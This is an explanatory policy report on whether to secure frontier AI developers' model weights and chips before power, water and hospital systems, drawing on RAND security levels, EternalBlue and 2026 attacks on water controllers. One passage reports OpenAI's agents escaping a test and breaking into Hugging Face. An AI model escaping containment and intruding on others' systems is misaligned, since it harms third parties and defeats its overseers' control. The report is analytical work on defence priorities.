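# Whether to secure frontier AI developers and chips before power, water and hospitals

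## What is being secured, and what it means to put it first

Artificial intelligence is making computer intrusions cheaper and faster, while the money, specialists and time available for defence remain limited. Governments therefore have to decide what to protect first. Some writers would start with the companies that build the most capable AI models, their data centres and the supply of specialised chips. Others would start with power grids, water systems and hospitals. Both groups ask for hardening, which means any change that makes a system harder to break into or limits the harm from a break-in. But the systems they want to harden differ greatly, as do the losses when an attack succeeds.

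### Model weights, chips and know-how

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training starts with a very large collection of numbers and adjusts them step by step until the model does well on its training data. The final numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned. Running the model mostly means passing a user's input through the weights in a long series of multiplications.

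The weights are stored as a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and a developer's technical lead can represent billions of dollars of work. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and the owner may not notice the loss because the original stays in place.

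According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things. One is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words of text). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights themselves.

Theft ends the developer's control over how people use the model. Customers normally use a closed model over the internet, while it runs on machines the developer manages. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and can also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban abusers. A thief with a private copy avoids the filters and monitoring, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. This loss of control is the basis of the main argument for securing AI developers first, which this report calls the multiplier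 argument. The argument is that stolen weights make many later attackers more capable, so preventing one theft protects many targets.

Some developers deliberately release their weights for anyone to download and run. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that running these open-weight models locally limits the capacity to monitor misuse. RAND points out that guarding any particular copy of a model has no value once the model is public. Securing a closed model therefore protects a capability only during the protected lead, the months between the closed model gaining that capability and a freely downloadable model matching it. A related term, the adaptation buffer, is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, which society can use to prepare. Rivals can shorten the protected lead without access to the weights through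 distillation, in which they train their own model on another model's outputs to acquire part of its ability.

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, cannot be copied over a network as model weights can. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took the equivalent of thousands of GPUs of the relevant type running for a year. An intruder in a training cluster might steal the weights, sabotage the machines or tamper with what runs on them. Data centre security therefore has to cover things unrelated to AI, and at the middle of RAND's scale of protection the developer has to secure even the suppliers of its air conditioners.

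Know-how is harder to pin down than either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the training methods and design tricks that make models better or cheaper. These are held in code, in documents and in researchers' heads, and experts at the RAND workshop behind the study said that some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief who takes the weights has a working model the same day, while one who takes a method can improve several generations of models, but only if they also have the chips, data and engineers to train them. Most criminals don't, which is one reason the debate about cyberattacks centres on the weights. Another is that a developer can lock weights, but not ideas, behind narrow interfaces, because few people need to read the whole weights file.

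### A pumping station

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. At a water pumping station, for example, pumps lift water into a storage tank that supplies the town. A sensor sends the water level to a small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller, which starts the pumps when the level drops and stops them when the tank is full. An operator, possibly miles away, monitors the station on a screen that is part of a larger system called SCADA. EPA's *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024) explains that SCADA gathers readings, lets staff send commands and keeps a log.

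The remote connection saves the utility a lot of driving, but it also gives intruders a way in. In late 2023, attackers got into a controller at a US water facility, probably through a weak password on a device exposed to the internet, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The local water authority took the system offline and ran the equipment by hand, and CISA knew of no risk to the drinking water.

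A wider wave of attacks came in July 2026. Intruders changed controllers' passwords to lock out the operators and altered network settings so that the devices disconnected. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some had to operate manually for a sustained period, as MeriTalk reported in *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. Others lost pressure or had flooding, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Loss of pressure matters because it can let untreated groundwater into the pipes through cracks.

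Locking operators out is a crude attack that staff notice quickly. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, describes one that is harder to notice. At one American site, the intruders left part of the controller's normal program in place and overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. The agencies also found cases where attackers had falsified the operators' displays and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns.

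WaterWorld's *What is operational technology (OT)?* distinguishes office security, which mostly protects the confidentiality of data, from OT security, which is about safety and continuous operation. Staff may lose their email if an office computer fails, but a failed controller may stop the pumps or make a tank overflow. After an attack, a utility with good backups can reload the controller and carry on, unless the attack has already broken a machine or hurt someone. A developer whose model weights have leaked can also carry on, but it can never make them secret again.

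Power grids use the same families of controllers. Hospitals depend more on ordinary computers for records, test results and scheduling, so an attack on the office network alone can delay treatment.

Some of the argument concerns catastrophic harm, which here means harm far greater than in past cyber incidents, such as mass deaths or damage near $100 billion. For comparison, NotPetya, a data-destroying attack that spread through many organisations, cost more than $10 billion, according to the estimate RAND cites.

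### The attackers, and a scale for stopping them

Criminals attack for money, often with old tools. Between 2015 and 2018, the makers of the SamSam ransomware, which locked victims' files until they paid, attacked computers that still had software flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. They reportedly took $5.9 million, according to RAND.

Activists attack for a cause and tend to choose whatever target is open. US agencies describe pro-Russia groups this way in a notice about opportunistic attacks on infrastructure, posted on the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* page.

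States want secrets, or the ability to disrupt an opponent. The FBI and its partner agencies say an Iranian-affiliated group has disrupted controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March 2026. It is less clear who carried out the July attacks on water utilities. Mondaq reports that two groups with links to Iran publicly claimed the attack on Minnesota's water systems, much as activists would, and that the official notice about the July incidents named no one.

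Since motive is so often uncertain, RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Its five security levels say which of them a developer's defences should be able to stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, up to roughly one person with limited training, several days and $1,000.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, up to roughly one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000.
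- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates of about ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, as well as disgruntled employees who already have access.
- SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state agencies, each comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million and the powers of a state behind them.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, on the order of 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion.

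The word "plausibly" comes from RAND's definition. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for it.

The scale measures resistance to the theft of model weights, not how well a pumping station would withstand an attack, so it can't show whether AI developers or critical infrastructure are further behind. RAND does note that US intelligence believes several foreign agencies can already penetrate and disrupt American infrastructure.

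### What "first" can mean

People who say one side should come first may be talking about money, experts, politics or timing. The answer may differ for each.

AI developers compete with power, water and hospitals for public money less than one might expect, because developers pay for most of their own security. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that large technology companies have both the resources and the self-interest to upgrade their defences, and asks Congress to fund weaker organisations instead, including local utilities. Small water providers are poorly placed to pay. Help Net Security argues in *It's time to sound the alarm on water sector cybersecurity* that years of underinvestment have left them unable to modernise or hire. A public grant to such a utility may pay for work that would otherwise never happen, whereas the same grant to a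 developer may only replace money the company would have spent anyway.

There is still a case for public help to developers. A company whose weights are stolen loses its investment, so it will pay to prevent theft. But it does not bear the losses of anyone the thieves go on to attack, so it may well spend less on security than the public would want.

Government experts are harder to divide between AI developers and utilities than money is. RAND expects that SL5 will probably require help from the national security community, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. Utilities need some of the same people. The National Security Agency and US Cyber Command co-signed the advisory on attacked controllers with the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy. A specialist in pump controllers is not much use in a data centre, but both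 sides want the few people who know how foreign intelligence services operate. According to CSIS, there are few technical AI experts and almost all of them work in the private sector, which limits how many a government can assign to anybody.

Political attention determines which rules pass and which failures officials have to answer for, and it tends to follow visible events. After the water attacks, support grew for stricter oversight of utilities and more money to help them, as Jones reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026). An undetected theft of model weights creates no such pressure, however serious it is.

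"First in time" is the most ambiguous of these, because the side that starts first need not finish first. CISA wants water utilities to take controllers off the open internet immediately and to replace default passwords, which are small jobs. RAND warns that parts of SL5 may take years, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who may one day need the highest levels of protection to plan buildings and staff vetting now. A government could start with the developers and still see the utilities finish their basic repairs long before any developer reaches SL5. Two people who disagree about who comes first in the budget could therefore agree on the timetable.

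### Why the question sharpened in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit unknown software flaws. CSIS judges that frontier models can now carry out operations that previously took skilled people. Leading US developers at first offered such models only to trusted companies and government bodies, so that defenders could begin repairs before attackers had similar tools. In June, a White House executive order called for a 30-day review of new frontier models before release.

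Some people would secure AI developers and chips first, arguing that a stolen model would strengthen every later attacker, including those who target water systems and hospitals. Others argue that power, water and hospitals should come first because people get hurt when these are attacked, and attackers already have tools good enough to do it.

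## The case for securing AI developers and chips first

The multiplier argument has four premises:

1. A handful of companies hold the most dangerous AI capabilities, in files kept at a limited number of sites.
2. Anyone who steals such a file can run the model without safeguards, monitoring or the risk of a ban.
3. Nobody can recall the file once copies exist.
4. Power companies, water utilities, hospitals and other possible targets are too numerous to harden before attackers put a stolen model to use.

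The conclusion is that preventing one theft protects every sector at once, whereas hardening a water utility protects only the people it serves.

### How well the premises hold up

Few people dispute that the capability is concentrated. RAND chose to study model weights, rather than training data or code, because weights combine all the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a frontier model hard to build. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent letters to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never before depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies, according to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report published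 in French.

The number of sites is less certain than the number of companies. Customers expect a commercial model to be online all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. RAND also lists less protected spare copies as one way a thief might reach the weights.

The stolen copy may never have had safeguards, which strengthens the premise about them. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, developers keep internal versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing and research. They may also have versions with extra training on, say, biological data, which show how dangerous a model could become after release. A thief who took one of these could skip retraining the model to stop refusing requests.

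Developers also cannot recall copies of a model once its weights leak. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model by January 2024. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open-weight models accept that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. That is close to the first premise of the multiplier argument, but they propose more openness rather than tighter security.

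The claim that there isn't time to harden everyone is the easiest to dispute. The United States has tens of thousands of water systems, many with very few staff, and attackers are getting faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between finding a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours now. An organisation that installs updates once a quarter can't keep up. But as far as anyone knows, attackers got this fast without stealing a frontier model, so their speed is a reason to help utilities immediately. Some repairs also don't depend on fixing a particular flaw in time. Taking a pump controller off the open internet blocks remote attackers from using any of its flaws, including those nobody has found yet.

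The argument includes chips and data centres because a model's weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip while the model runs. A developer that encrypts the weights everywhere else still depends on the chip maker to protect them there. A thief would also need chips to run a stolen model. Restricting access to chips, for instance through export controls, would limit how many copies could run at once, although running a model takes so little computing power that a small group would not need many chips.

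### What the comparison depends on

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that developers should come first. Some invented numbers make the gap in the argument easier to see. Suppose a country has 10,000 utilities and hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a serious attack this year, and a stolen model would double that to 2%. A theft would cause 100 extra attacks. If better security at the developer cuts the chance of a theft from 30% to 10%, it prevents 20 attacks on average. The same effort spent on halving the risk at 500 of the utilities prevents about three, so with these numbers securing the developer is much the better choice.

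Now suppose the stolen model adds little to the tools attackers already have and raises each target's risk from 1% to only 1.05%. A theft then causes five extra attacks, so the developer's better security prevents one on average. The work on 500 utilities still prevents about three.

A theft affects all 10,000 targets in both versions, so the multiplier is the same. The answer changes because the theft adds less to each target's risk. How much a real theft would add depends largely on how far the stolen model is ahead of open-weight models.

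### Harm that hardened utilities would not prevent

Two further grounds for putting developers first do not depend on attacks against infrastructure at all.

One is help with biological weapons. A country could secure every pump and hospital network and still be exposed to someone who used a stolen model to develop a pathogen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers it plausible that within six to twelve months models will make a jump in biological ability comparable to the one Anthropic's Mythos made in hacking, and adds that detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up in biology. The essay offers no measurements to support this forecast. If the forecast is right, a single theft could do far more harm than any cyberattack so far, even if the thief never shared the model. Khanna similarly wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

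The other reason is that a rival state could use stolen weights to speed up its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for SL5, the highest level of protection, mainly for a developer that is close to automating this research. A model that can do AI research helps to build its successor, which may be even better at research. At that stage, they argue, more of a model's value comes from work inside the company than from customers. A state that copied the weights could continue the research from the same point as the owner, so it has a strong incentive to steal them, or to sabotage a rival that is ahead. The standard therefore covers tampering and disruption as well as theft.

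Politicians in both American parties have taken up this concern. Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies on 29 April 2026 to ask how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Letters from Khanna, a Democrat, asked companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that if China stole an advanced model's weights, it could wipe out the American lead with one click.

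That is probably too strong. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model as a researcher and to train whatever it designed, as well as engineers who could use the results. Rivals also erode much of the lead by other means. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs, while few cases of stolen weights are known. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Securing the weights would not stop this distillation, although a rival would gain more from stealing them.

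How much the research argument matters also depends on what the reader wants to protect. It gives a government worried about its position against China a strong reason to secure AI developers and chips first, but it is of little use to a hospital director deciding whether patients will be safe next year.

### How far the supporters go

These supporters all want developers to be much better protected, but most do not say that developers should come before utilities. RAND's researchers call for investment well beyond what companies are on course to make, but they studied only the theft of weights and left out models that are not critical to secure. They also say that assessing large-scale risks to society is still a new field, so they do not claim to know which models would justify the expense. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and do not discuss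 how else the money and experts might be used.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a ranking in *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda published in July. They interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, held a workshop, and had the participants score possible projects. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets scored highest for importance. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights also made the top ten.

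The participants compared projects within AI security, so the ranking can't show that deterring theft matters more than repairing a water system. The ranking also changed when participants scored cost-effectiveness, with a shared library of security tools and guidance coming first. Gekker and colleagues also want better coordination against AI-enabled threats to critical infrastructure, and they say this coordination must extend well beyond the developers.

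The authors' commercial interests also deserve some weight. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers and told them about the conflict. This makes a distorted ranking less likely, although the people best qualified to judge AI security often sell it too.

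### EternalBlue, a theft that armed others

The most useful precedent is the theft of EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an intruder take over a machine across a network without a password and without anyone clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years.

At some point the agency lost control of the tool. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April.

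On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and the American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of the 236 National Health Service trusts that run England's hospitals and ambulances, and infected 595 general practices. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

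The data-destroying NotPetya attack followed on 27 June. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread using EternalBlue and a related tool from the same leak, along with passwords it collected from infected machines. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. Several Western governments blamed the Russian military.

Those who would secure AI developers first see this as an example of the multiplier. One agency lost a tool, and within eleven weeks of its publication two other states had reportedly used it against hospitals, shipping and thousands of other targets. Neither state had to find the flaw itself. Better security at that one agency might have spared all of those targets.

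Those who would secure utilities and hospitals first can point out that Microsoft's update was available 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. The National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and that relatively simple steps would have protected them. If the hospitals had installed the update, the theft would have done them little harm through WannaCry. NotPetya supports their case less well, because the stolen passwords let it reach computers that had the update. Stopping it also required networks divided into separate parts, and backups that the attack could not reach.

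Stolen weights would be harder to neutralise than EternalBlue, but also harder to use. EternalBlue relied on one flaw, so one update could fix it everywhere once Microsoft knew what to fix. A capable model can search for new flaws, so no single update would make it harmless. But EternalBlue was a small program that ran on ordinary computers and worked at once on any exposed machine, while a stolen frontier model takes up terabytes, needs specialised chips and still has to find a way into each target.

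### Would a state share what it stole?

The main logical objection to the multiplier argument is that a state which steals weights will probably keep them to itself, in which case the theft strengthens one attacker rather than all of them. The state steals the weights to gain an advantage, and every copy it gives away reduces that advantage. Sharing also makes it more likely that the victim will discover the theft and fix the weakness that made it possible.

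The objection is stronger because of who can carry out such a theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier developers at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates but not states. States are therefore the thieves most likely to succeed, and they are also the least likely to share the weights. Criminals who would sell the weights have a smaller chance of getting them, though not zero. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. But the group reportedly gained the use of the model, which a developer can cut off, and nobody has reported that it copied the weights.

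There is also some evidence that states hoard what they obtain. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of the National Security Agency's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers put theirs online. The group apparently kept the tools for its own operations, and other attackers got them only after the Shadow Brokers' leak.

One reply is that a single state can do a great deal of damage without sharing a stolen model. The governments accused of WannaCry and NotPetya each hit thousands of organisations with one operation. A stolen model could let a small military or intelligence unit run many more operations at once, harming every sector it targeted. This reply preserves only part of the multiplier argument, because preventing a theft would then prevent only the damage that one state would do with the model, and a state that fears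 retaliation may hold back from attacks that a criminal would attempt.

A state might also spread the capability on purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the free release of Chinese models as a strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on them. If a Chinese developer used stolen American weights to improve a model and then released it, the capability would reach everyone. The committee's finding about extracted capabilities does not establish that this has happened with stolen weights. A sudden leap in a free model might also expose the theft, but it would be unwise to assume that every state prefers secrecy.

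Even if a thief hoards stolen weights, someone else may steal them in turn. The United States did not choose to share the EternalBlue exploit, but North Korea and Russia still obtained it. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and a foreign agency holding stolen weights would have its own careless staff, contractors and enemies. The two model leaks that RAND cites also began outside the developers. Meta gave its model to approved researchers, and a copy was on a public forum about a week later. Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

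There is a real risk that stolen weights will leak from the thief to other attackers, but the leak would matter only if it came soon after the theft. A foreign agency would probably guard stolen weights more closely than Meta's researchers guarded theirs, and a file of several terabytes is harder to smuggle out than a small hacking tool like EternalBlue, which the National Security Agency reportedly used for more than five years before it became public. If a stolen model stayed secret that long, and a free model matched it within a year or two, the leak would give other attackers nothing new.

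## The case for securing power, water and hospitals first

People who would start with utilities and hospitals don't have to deny that a stolen model would be dangerous. They make three separate arguments, and any one of them can stand if the others fail:

- Exposure: lives depend directly on these systems, and attackers can enter many of them without a frontier model.
- Robustness: a hardened pumping station resists attackers whichever model they use and however they got it, while a secured developer stops only theft from that developer.
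- Failure of denial: dangerous capabilities will reach attackers anyway, so society has to be ready for them.

### Exposure

In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems, most often through controllers wired directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA (2026) told utilities to take simple steps, including disconnecting controllers, replacing default passwords and accepting remote connections only from known computers. It warned that even well-run utilities should check their connections, because staff and contractors sometimes install undocumented modems that routine scans miss.

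One contractor can expose many utilities. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) notes that outside firms had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may let attackers repeat a success at the firms' other customers. If a contractor corrects its standard set-up, all its customers benefit, so securing utilities also has a multiplier effect, though a smaller one than securing AI developers and chips.

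So far AI has mostly made familiar attacks easier. In August the NSA (2026) and partner agencies reported that attackers were targeting Siemens controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies again recommended ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and restricting access. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a security specialist who said attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. AI now saves them much of that work, but even perfect security at every AI developer would not fix weak passwords.

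It is less clear how much the choice of model matters. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos, a security company, gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. The three best models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

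Both sides can cite these results. An attacker with a free model already gets a sound plan more than a third of the time. But a thief who stole one of the top three models would do far better, and the multiplier argument depends on that kind of gap. Three other closed models that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, so stealing one of those would have given the thief no advantage over the best free model on this test.

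These were also only plans. The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The same report describes a real attack on a Mexican water utility in January. The intruders used Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, without stealing its weights. It helped them identify monitoring interfaces, but they failed to break into the operational controls.

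The absence of worse disasters is poor evidence that infrastructure is secure. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argued in early 2024 in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* that major failures are rare mainly because states choose not to cause them. He called this a "cyberattack overhang" and worried that AI would give similar abilities to groups with less to fear from retaliation. His argument supports hardening infrastructure, but it is also a reason to limit such groups' access to the best models, which Newman also favored.

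### Robustness

The robustness argument draws on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides the path from a new AI capability to serious harm into five stages. In an attack on a town's water, for example, a developer might first build a model that is good at hacking. The model then spreads to more people through sale, release or theft. One of them uses it against the water utility. The attack stops the pumps, which Bernardi and colleagues call the initial harm. The town then runs short of water and its hospital has to move patients, which is the impact.

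Capability-modifying interventions change which capabilities exist or how far they spread. A developer might decline to build the model, train it to refuse requests or release it only to selected customers. Protecting the weights belongs here, because it limits who gets the model. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. It has three forms:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. International agreements to track down and prosecute attackers are one example.
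- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws first.
- Remedy reduces the damage after an attack succeeds, through measures such as backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting the grid.

Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where governments can both cut emissions and build flood defences. They want adaptation to complement limits on AI capabilities, and they make no claim about how well their example measures would work. Their framework therefore helps explain the robustness argument, but it does not show that utilities should come first.

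A utility that takes its controllers off the open internet blocks that route for every attacker, whether a criminal with a free model, a spy agency with a stolen one or a teenager with none. Securing a developer's model weights protects only against their theft, so an attacker can still misuse the same model through an ordinary account, steal another developer's model or download a free one.

Sometimes there is no human attacker. Aspen Digital (2026), the technology programme of an American think tank, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perfect protection against theft would not have prevented this, but better containment of models during testing might have. Containment is also part of a developer's security, so the incident is a stronger argument against guarding weights alone than against securing developers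 in general.

Securing one AI developer protects many targets, but only against attacks that use that developer's models. If attackers had nowhere else to get a capable model, this would usually be a better investment than securing one utility. The more alternatives they have, the stronger the case for the utility, because securing it protects that one target against attacks using models from many sources.

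### Can anyone deny attackers the technology?

Bernardi and colleagues expect more alternatives to appear because training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 took. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more and more organisations, and eventually perhaps individuals.

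In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call efforts to keep AI from spreading "nonproliferation", by analogy with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the frontier within months. They accept export controls on chips, the obvious candidate for a bottleneck, as a modest measure, but think these controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

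Advocates of securing infrastructure first argue that to deny attackers access to advanced AI, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access too, and tighten the rules each time models improved. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these restrictions, and the damage would be greater if nobody had strengthened the likely targets. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, doesn't depend on a single point of control.

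Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches automatically for flaws. For years, such tools have worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them more effectively than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems. They concede that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended now. The precedent is therefore weaker for hospitals and small utilities. A large software company can run such a tool and repair the flaws it finds, but a water utility with three employees may have nobody to do either.

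Much of this argument concerns restrictions on who may use a model rather than protection against theft. A developer could guard its weights closely and still sell access to almost anyone. Most of the drawbacks that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, such as licensing and government control over research, would not arise from better security at a data centre. Their point about time also applies to theft, because securing the weights helps only while the developer's lead lasts.

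They also apply resilience to biological weapons, with proposals that include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures partly address the fear that a thief could use a stolen model to develop a pathogen. But they support the case for adaptation in general, and they would compete with water pumps and hospitals for public money.

### Restrictions and help in 2026

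The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from better defences. It also fears that gated releases will concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. But it accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind.

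In August, Aspen Digital accused the US government of putting restrictions on models ahead of help for infrastructure operators. Soon after the June order on reviewing new frontier models, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models for 18 days. OpenAI reportedly agreed to a controlled release of its next models, and members of Congress proposed letting the government order dangerous models shut down. As for help, the government announced a clearinghouse for software flaws, but Aspen Digital found it unclear how this would help organisations that can't fix the flaws themselves.

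Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic help, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Aspen Digital wants CISA to give operators a catalogue of useful AI tools, along with training and people who can check the results. It warns that without that support, the tools would produce more noise than useful findings.

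Aspen Digital's charge was somewhat too strong even in August, because the Energy Department had published a plan in April that included Project Armor, a five-year effort to assess and upgrade energy sites, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). On 31 August, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, which offers free help to water utilities, including rural ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026). This weakens the charge but doesn't refute it, since the project is a six-month pilot in one state.

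Less evidence supports Stimson's claim that restricting models diverts resources from utilities. Stimson points to a proposed $700 million cut to CISA's 2027 budget, but doesn't show that the money would go to controlling AI. Efforts to secure utilities also face older obstacles that have nothing to do with protecting AI models. Sabin reports that the Environmental Protection Agency tried under President Biden to require basic security at water utilities, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

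Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better explanation, which is that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, any of which can delay it. But the executive branch can restrict a handful of companies on its own, and the burden falls on firms that many people blame for the risk. If they are right, relaxing the rules on AI developers would not by itself help utilities much.

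Prioritizing AI security may divert attention from critical infrastructure more easily than it diverts money. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026) complains that AI models and office networks are getting security attention while operational technology lags far behind. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for operational technology, so he has a commercial reason to make this argument.

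The AI companies themselves have called for more help for utilities. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations issued an open letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, because AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* summarised this as having only months to prepare.

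The letter's signatories ask governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They ask AI companies to provide model access, funding, training and hands-on support. None of their specific requests to AI companies concerns the theft of those companies' own model weights, though they ask every organisation to raise its security standards. As Axios points out, the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Many of them sell the AI tools and security services that they urge others to adopt. The letter is good evidence that developers consider help for utilities urgent, but the signatories did not say it should come before protecting weights.

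On 8 October Anthropic launched a programme to build its models into the products of companies that serve infrastructure operators, according to Hitachi (2026), a founding partner. The same month, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, urged organisations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks and return to basic security practices, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat*.

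### The utilities that nobody reaches

Hardening protects only the sites where someone carries it out. In October, Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) announced a first phase of free equipment, software and training for up to 500 small utilities. They estimate that more than 50,000 may need support, so this phase would reach about 1% of them.

That leaves plenty of other targets for an attacker who doesn't mind which utility they hit. In the invented example in the previous section, halving the risk at 500 utilities prevented about three attacks. If the attackers moved on to the next exposed controller, the work might prevent none, although the 500 towns would still be safer. Securing a developer may avoid this problem, because a thief who fails to steal its model can move on only if another developer has a similar model and weaker security.

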